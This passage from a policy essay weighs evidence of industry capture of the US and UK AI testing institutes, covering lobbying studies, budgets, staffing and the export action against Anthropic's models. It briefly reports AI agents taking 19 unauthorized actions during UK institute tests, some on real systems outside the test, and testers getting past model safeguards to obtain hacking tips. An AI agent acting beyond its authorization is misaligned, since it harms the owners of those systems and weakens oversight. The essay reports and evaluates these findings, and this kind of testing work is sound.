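Another common criticism is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Gomez made this argument years before he used the word "cartel". Fortune (2023) reported that he considered debates about human extinction a distraction. He challenged doomsday predictions again in September 2026, according to Kervin (2026), in *AI companies need to show their work*.

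Yew and Judge describe a more specific version, in which regulators overlook the workers who help build advanced models because they focus on what the models can do. Ramzanali and Lenhart extend the point to markets, arguing that AI companies depend on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call such laws "wholly incomplete" for dealing with surveillance and concentrated markets. They want a new expert agency to handle these problems along with safety testing.

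CAISI's listed duties partly support this criticism, because they do not cover working conditions or monopoly. A legislator who treated CAISI as the government's full response to AI would leave many problems unaddressed.

However, attention to one kind of harm doesn't have to reduce attention to another. Anthropic, for example, backed the Illinois bill on harm to children while campaigning on catastrophic risks. The criticism would be stronger if a catastrophe bill had replaced a bill on present harms, or had overridden state laws on discrimination or child safety. Anthropic's October draft would have left such laws in place.

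As marketing, warnings about AI's dangers also have drawbacks for the company that makes them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations of using frightening scenarios to sell products. But Baker, the investor who attacked Amodei in August, complained that such warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers. Amodei blamed a wider crisis of trust. Erickson mentions a report that Anthropic planned to list public backlash against AI as a risk to its investors. Warnings could still help a company win the rules it wants or attract customers who care about safety.

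### Rules that are too strict and too weak

Sacks expects AI companies to use their influence to obtain rules that are too strict for small competitors, while Yew and Judge expect them to obtain rules that are too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all. Evidence for one prediction can therefore count against the other. For example, a voluntary institute can't shut anyone out of the market, so it fits Yew and Judge's prediction but not Sacks's.

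Both could be right about the same rule if it were expensive to follow but did little for safety. The table separates the two questions.

| | Protects the public well | Protects the public poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Expensive for small companies** | Safety tests for new drugs | The official status of credit-rating agencies, as Gomez describes it |
| **Cheap for small companies** | Strict audits for large developers only, with power to block a model | Voluntary tests whose results a company can ignore |

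Tech Policy Press described a European proposal that would let companies use sensitive personal data to train AI if they had "appropriate" safeguards. Small companies might struggle to document what counted as appropriate, while the dominant companies might in effect be free to process such data on a large scale.

A law could also have both faults if it put the burden on the wrong companies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule that applied only to specialists led the developer to do less on safety. If the specialists were small firms and the developer was a large one, such a rule would burden the small firms, spare the large one and reduce safety.

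The audit in Illinois's SB 315 comes close to what critics of capture describe, because the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Yew and Judge could object to this more easily than Sacks could, since start-ups are exempt. If Illinois removed the size threshold without changing the audit, start-ups would have to pay for audits too, and the public would gain little. Keeping the threshold answers Sacks's objection but doesn't improve the audit. In a better audit, the auditor would examine the model itself, and someone would have the power to act on a bad result.

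## What interviews and document studies have measured

Most of the critics' evidence is examples they chose themselves. Since 2024, researchers have tried to be more systematic by interviewing policy experts, labelling news articles and counting the sources in comments to federal agencies. None of the researchers set out to study the campaign for a federal institute, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

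### A test with two parts

Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence brought it about and it harms the public. A useless law that Congress passes out of confusion therefore isn't capture, and neither is a good law that companies persuaded it to pass.

The public interest is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people could therefore agree on how companies obtained a voluntary institute and still disagree about whether it was capture, if one cares most about innovation and the other about accountability.

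### What policy experts said in early 2024

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the first joint letter to Congress. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. Wei and colleagues chose people for their expertise and through referrals. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the study contains no current insider's account of what the companies wanted.

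They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials at offices, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape research through funding, computing power and jobs |
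| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for content or build close ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies fund candidates or offer favors such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more than they can read |

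The numbers count the interviews that raised each channel and don't measure how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting came up in almost four times as many interviews as donations, but it isn't necessarily almost four times as powerful.

Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to the institute. Some experts worried that companies' voluntary commitments and safety policies would become the starting point for regulation. The Illinois audit later came close to this, because it checks a developer against its own safety framework.

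Most interviewees feared weak rules or no rules, rather than strict rules that would keep rivals out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars.

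The interviewees also gave several reasons why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would then have little more to spend while its competitors would have to catch up. This is similar to Darren Kimura's explanation of OpenAI's request for stricter rules in California two years later.

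Most of the experts didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. None suggested that companies were seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions, a category that would include making an institute deliberately weak. This is only weak evidence in the companies' favor, because AISI was a few months old at the time and the campaign to authorize it had barely begun.

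Wei and colleagues recommended fully funding NIST to make the government less dependent on the industry's expertise. But the former staffer noticed that when congressional offices gain technical experts, they sometimes become less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. A stronger CAISI could have both effects.

### Counting capture in the news

A larger study from June 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. It identifies 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

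The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that they had collected themselves. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for stories about AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, published around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the title, choosing Reuters because an earlier analysis had rated it the most reliable source. That left 683. After reading the titles they kept 181, from which they sampled 75.

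The title words included general terms such as "policy" and "rule", but also "OpenAI", "Google", "Meta" and "Musk", so the sample leans towards stories that involve companies.

The results depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

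Two researchers independently labelled each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct mistakes, but with so little initial agreement, a different pair of researchers might well have reached a different total.

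Even a perfectly reliable total would not measure how much capture occurs, because many of the labels, such as "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws, don't require any policy to have changed. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model may do a lot of harm without influencing anyone who writes or enforces the law.

The total also depends on what reporters learn and choose to cover. Suppose companies weaken a bill in ten private meetings, and Reuters hears about one. Another company complains publicly about the bill and appears in three stories. The count would be one private meeting and three complaints, although only the meetings had any effect.

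Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or find its causes. Their data therefore can't support their conclusion that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

The study is more useful as a record of how companies and their allies argue. The researchers found some justification for leaving the industry alone in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the 11 arguments they identified was for strict rules. These findings fit Yew and Judge's worry about weak regulation better than Sacks's worry about strict regulation. However, the articles end in March 2025, more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI published their plans for compulsory federal testing.

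### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Federal agencies invite public comments before they make a rule, and sometimes before they decide whether to make one. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory on 40 AI-related dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies.

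The researchers started with 13,698 comments. They removed those shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. When tested on comments the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their format.

The table compares the number of citations in comments of equal length. The statistical model also accounts for differences between dockets and for organizations that commented more than once.

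| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

A typical business comment would have about four citations, while a university comment of the same length would have almost ten. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade groups cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to their trade groups. If so, counting companies alone would understate what the industry supplies.

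Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. I think this is right about the evidence per page, but Wagner worried about the total amount. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which excludes any advantage companies gain from writing more. In their model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote 20 pages would cite about as many sources as a university that wrote ten. The attachments the researchers removed could also add to the burden on officials.

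Counting citations also misses information that only companies have. A developer that tells an agency how often its safeguards fail in internal tests has nothing to cite. CAISI depends on developers for such information, so the study can't show whether developers have captured the agency.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as industry commenters had done in a study of public health policy. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter, but 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organizations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups.

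In the figures from Tran and colleagues, 15.6 percent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3 percent for universities. This contradicts the paper's statement that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did rely more on preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

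### Who gets a hearing

Other researchers have measured access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported that 78 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The group also reported, in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), that only 9 percent of the members of the EU committee that writes AI standards came from civil society. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports from US state AI committees, suggests that industry had the most central role in most of the committees.

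Individuals can send more responses to open consultations than companies do. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that individuals sent 36 percent of the responses to an Australian government request for comments on AI, and companies sent about 24 percent.

Having more meetings doesn't always mean having more influence. Corporate Europe Observatory itself thinks that two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, made the decisive difference in the negotiations over the AI Act because the French and German governments listened to them. A count of meetings with the Commission would have suggested that the large American companies had more influence.

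In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 for signs that industry witnesses had changed how senators talk. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values.

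Some of the examples fit this account. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without Altman's caveat. Another example doesn't fit, because the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, and Nvidia's William Dally used it at the third. Both could have taken it from ordinary conversation.

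Leach's witness numbers are also hard to use. Leach reports that 21 people testified but elsewhere says industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. The witness list places the academic Yoshua Bengio partly in the technology industry, although he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Leach did the coding alone and didn't trace the senators' statements to any bill.

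### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers better evidence, because investigators could compare companies' requests with successive drafts. The code is voluntary and describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, with feedback from about 1,000 participants.

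Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, drew on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while some 350 other organizations did not. At the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered only the top ten. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The other participants did outnumber the developers, but they did not have more access.

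The investigators found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the list of risks developers must check for to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of outside datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated, and the timing of the change, after their request, is consistent with their having influenced the drafters. But the Commission was already trying to cut regulation, and the US government was pressing it to be lenient with American companies, so the drafters might have softened the text anyway. The investigators also describe mainly requests that succeeded, so it isn't clear how many failed. They published their findings in April 2025,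 before the code was final.

Two months later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access. Campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

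The most relevant finding for the American institute is that the companies had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. A civil society participant thought the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to keep them. CAISI has a similar problem because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. A company can therefore weaken a voluntary scheme by threatening to leave, even if its arguments persuade nobody.

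Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the Digital Omnibus, a later set of proposals that would relax several EU laws on data and AI. Some of the matches are close. For example, the trade group DigitalEurope asked the Commission to clarify that coded data isn't personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone from it, and the Commission proposed roughly that.

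Other matches are weaker. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort, but the Commission proposed to let them refuse when a person was abusing the right to ask. The two groups concluded that insurers had probably done most to secure the change on automated decisions. Technology companies would also gain from it, so someone who looked only at who benefited could easily have blamed the wrong industry.

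The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records that Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, while Google and Meta did not respond.

### Effects on public opinion

A company's support for an institute might also influence the public. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more tended to favor AI regulation, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI.

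The survey shows only that trust in AI companies goes together with less support for stricter laws. If trust causes people to want fewer laws, a company could reduce the demand for them by backing an institute, provided this made the company seem more trustworthy. But people who think AI is safe may trust the companies and oppose restrictions for that reason. An experiment could test whether a company's support for safety measures changes people's views by telling half of the respondents that OpenAI supports a testing bill and then asking everyone whether Congress should do more. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

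### Why no study connects influence with capture

The table shows what each of the main studies observed. *DOCKET* (2026) covers American federal rules in general, but its method could be useful for studying AI rules. The study used a language model to match public comments with changes in the final rules and to judge whether the agency had adopted each suggestion.

| Study | What it observes of industry influence | What it observes of policy |
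|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' accounts of how companies operate | Experts' opinions |
| Birhane and colleagues | Tactics that appear in news stories | Only what a story happens to mention |
| Tran and colleagues | Sources cited in written comments | Nothing |
| Leach | Testimony at hearings | Senators' statements, but no bills |
| Corporate Europe Observatory on the code | Lobbying papers and access to meetings | Changes between drafts |
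| Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on the Omnibus | Written lobbying positions | The Commission's proposals |
| *DOCKET* | Requests in public comments | Final rules, mostly on other subjects |

Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments had influenced agencies, because many of the dockets had not led to any regulation. Even when an agency has made a rule, its explanation of why is not reliable evidence that comments influenced it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court.

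Even a complete record of requests and results could mislead about who persuaded legislators more often, because legislators may have already planned some of the requested changes. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes to a bill and get 20, while campaign groups ask for 40 and get 10. If legislators had already planned 15 of the companies' changes and none of the campaign groups', the companies persuaded them on 5 of the other 25 requests, or 20 percent, while the campaign groups persuaded them on 10 of 40, or 25 percent.

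To find out what legislators had planned, a researcher would need early drafts, internal messages or a comparison with a similar bill that attracted less lobbying. New York's RAISE Act might be a good place to start, because it lost a specific audit requirement during negotiations. The researcher could compare what companies and campaign groups requested with each version of the bill, and with the Illinois bill that kept an audit.

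The federal institute is harder to study in this way. Critics suspect that it made Congress less likely to pass a strict law. No such law exists, so researchers have no final text to compare with the companies' requests, and Congress has many other reasons for not passing laws.

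## How the institutes have behaved towards the companies they test

CAISI and the UK institute have both existed since late 2023, long enough to check them for signs of capture. A captured institute might avoid awkward questions, keep bad results quiet, or be staffed largely by people who hope to work for the developers. Both institutes have shown some of these signs, but in 2026 the most visible interference with CAISI came from the White House rather than the companies.

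### What the evaluators can see

The UK institute's access to models began with a vague promise in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that when the two sides tried to work out what "early or priority access" meant, the government asked for the models' weights, or trained parameters. The companies refused because anyone who stole the weights would have the model, and other governments would soon ask for the same. Officials dropped the request, privately conceded that it had been a mistake, and decided that it was more important to keep the companies friendly.

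This looks like a mild case of information capture, since the government's reliance on the companies' goodwill limited what it asked for. But the companies had a real security concern, and officials had found that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask for model weights again if it needed them, and that a purely voluntary system makes it hard not to care about staying on good terms with the companies.

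In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the British tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, because some researchers worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They might instead ask for help with a harmless virus, because a model that can design advanced experiments on one can probably do so for a dangerous virus.

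Accounts of the AI Security Institute's current access differ. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star, reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. On its website, the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if some companies share more than others, or if the access covers safeguards but not training.

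CAISI's access is deeper in one respect, because developers often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. It can also call on a taskforce of specialists from other parts of the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

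The terms of CAISI's agreements are less clear. When NIST announced new agreements in May 2026, it didn't say how either side could end them or who would decide whether to publish a result. The agreements are voluntary, so developers can presumably leave.

### Tests and releases

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The improvements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 show that its work can change a product. But NIST didn't name any model that either company had postponed or withheld because of the tests.

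The best example of a test that changed a model before release is the UK institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the 2025 release. The article's author holds a Google fellowship, and the institute also tests Google, though this example concerns a competitor.

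A company loses much less by repairing a flaw on schedule than by missing a launch. A stronger test of an institute's influence would be a case in which the repair took longer than the company wanted to wait. No such case is well documented for either institute. When the American government held back models in June 2026, other officials made the decisions.

Forty evaluations without a known delay could mean that the models had no serious flaws, that companies fixed the flaws quietly, or that CAISI's staff didn't push for a delay. The first explanation is unlikely, because CAISI tests models from the same companies as the UK institute, which has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

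Even a thorough test can't certify that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science isn't strong enough to rule out every danger, and that some of the necessary experiments can only be done inside the companies.

An institute can also miss a harm it isn't looking for. In a parliamentary debate reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the UK institute's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. The institute focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior, and CEPA doesn't list xAI among the companies that recently agreed to give it early access. The complaint is therefore better evidence of gaps in the British system than of favoritism towards xAI.

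### Who gets to read the results

The UK institute publishes some findings quickly. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the institute's warning that Mythos could break into well-defended systems was much the same as what Anthropic had already said when it decided not to release the model publicly.

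More tellingly, the institute has published findings that embarrassed the companies and itself. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes 122 test runs in July 2026 in which AI agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions, some on real systems outside the test. The institute found no resulting harm. Still, it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, citing security and the companies' intellectual property.

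CAISI has less freedom to publish. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order of 2 June. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

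The June order had assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd noted that the NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its findings where possible, because outside researchers build on them.

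The end of the reports isn't clear evidence of industry influence, although it would benefit a developer whose model did badly. The week before, OpenAI had publicly asked for a stronger CAISI, and its June plan would have required developers to publish the institute's findings. The officials also had a security reason for not publishing, since a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers.

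Keeping the rules themselves secret is harder to defend, because a small developer can't prepare for a review whose standards it hasn't seen. In September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models, and warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, which usually oppose regulation.

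### Staff who come from the developers

Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is at the companies that build them, so both institutes recruit there. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI. Irving and the institute's research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

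People who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but they may also share its assumptions or hope to go back. Some of the UK institute's staff call their work a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. The possibility of such moves gives staff a reason to avoid antagonising people in the industry, though the moves don't show that anyone went easy on a future employer.

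Britain dealt with at least one financial conflict of interest by having Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sell his stake in the company after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

The United States handled a similar case differently in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but was forced out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk, summarizing the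 Post's report, wrote that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

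There was a legitimate reason for concern, because Burns would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models. But he had given up his financial interest, and he could have left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. He had also worked at OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests too, but the reported objection was only to Anthropic. If the Post's account is right, the case looks more like part of the government's quarrel with Anthropic than a general effort to keep the industry out.

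His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. CAISI had three leaders in about three months while the government was deciding how to control the most capable models.

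### Budgets

The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $15 million in less than three hours.

The UK institute receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year, nearly six times CAISI's budget. It also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

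Higher salaries don't explain Britain's advantage. The UK institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000, or about $195,000, and IFP assumes almost the same salary for CAISI's technical staff. Both are far below the multimillion-dollar packages that some British staff gave up.

The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks this would fund only a limited institute, with basic tests and little capacity to work with industry, and that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP signed the October 2024 letter and campaigns for a larger CAISI, so it has a reason to define the tasks broadly. But $84 million is close to what Britain already spends on its own institute.

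A small budget can produce the same results as capture. An evaluator with two weeks and little computing power will run the tests the developer has already prepared, even if neither wants an easy result. But if the companies had wanted the institute to stay weak, they would have had little reason to sign letters asking Congress to fund it.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI has been much more public about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones. When it announced its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on 25 September 2025, it left the details of the security problems to the companies' own blog posts. Five days later it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with "shortcomings and risks" in the title. It evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026.

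American developers benefit when their government tells customers that a Chinese competitor's product is weaker and less secure, so a skeptic could reasonably call such statements a service to American companies. The Office of Senator Budd presents them as one of CAISI's achievements, because they help businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

The difference in treatment has other possible explanations. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement or a promise of confidentiality. Assessing foreign models is also one of its official duties, and $16 million of the 2027 request is partly for evaluations of Chinese models. The administration would probably want these reports even if no American company had asked for them.

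The findings may also be correct. CAISI compared V4 Pro with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. The security findings are harder to judge without knowing how an American model would do on the same tests. In late 2024, before the change of administration, the American and British institutes reported that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards in a version of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

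Critics could test the charge of favoritism by asking CAISI to run its DeepSeek tests on downloadable American models and publish both sets of results in the same form. CAISI could not reasonably refuse on grounds of confidentiality, because those models are public too. To show capture, critics would also need evidence that American developers had influenced the choice of tests or the decision to publish.

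### The action against Anthropic

The export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline began on 12 June 2026. The dispute started a few weeks earlier, when the White House learned that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened to impose export controls, while a source close to Anthropic said it had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

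1. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He was concerned that users could jailbreak Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, meaning get around their safeguards.
2. The next day, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States.
3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.
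4. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.
5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls.

The two sides disagree about who was at fault. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, so if any jailbreak were a reason for withdrawal, a government could withdraw almost any model.

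Some of the complaints had little to do with the model. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a better attitude from Anthropic might be enough to resolve them. The government had already fought the company over military use of its models, and a federal judge had found that the Pentagon's action in that dispute was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Officials denied any connection between that dispute and the complaints.

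CAISI seems to have played a supporting role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick, the commerce secretary, discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. The article describes the export controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other developers.

The action is strong evidence that Anthropic had not captured the government. It doesn't rule out influence by another company, since the immediate trigger was a call from Amazon, which develops competing models. But Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so it had something to lose too, and its warning may have been sincere. It is worrying that a product could become unavailable a day after one chief executive contacted a cabinet member, with no published standard for judging whether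 the warning justified the action.

Five Democratic senators called this process "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" in a letter on 3 August, though they accepted that the security concerns might be real (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which laws the administration was relying on, what part CAISI and other agencies played, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether they would treat developers with similar models alike. In their view, only a law could provide a rigorous and predictable process.

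### The White House task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as coordinating federal policy and the government's dealings with industry. Eight days after the announcement, Reuters reported that CAISI officials were to move to the White House.

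This could give the testers more influence, because they would work close to the people who decide whether to restrict a model. They might also find it harder to report results the president's advisers didn't want to hear. An evaluator who works for a political task force may have to consider how a result will affect a negotiation, whereas one in a measurement agency can defend it as a measurement.

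Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton on 13 October. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to give the institute enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the national laboratories and qualified private testers to be able to examine models independently. Having several sources of test results would make it harder for a company or the White House to suppress an unwelcome result.

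### Politicians or companies

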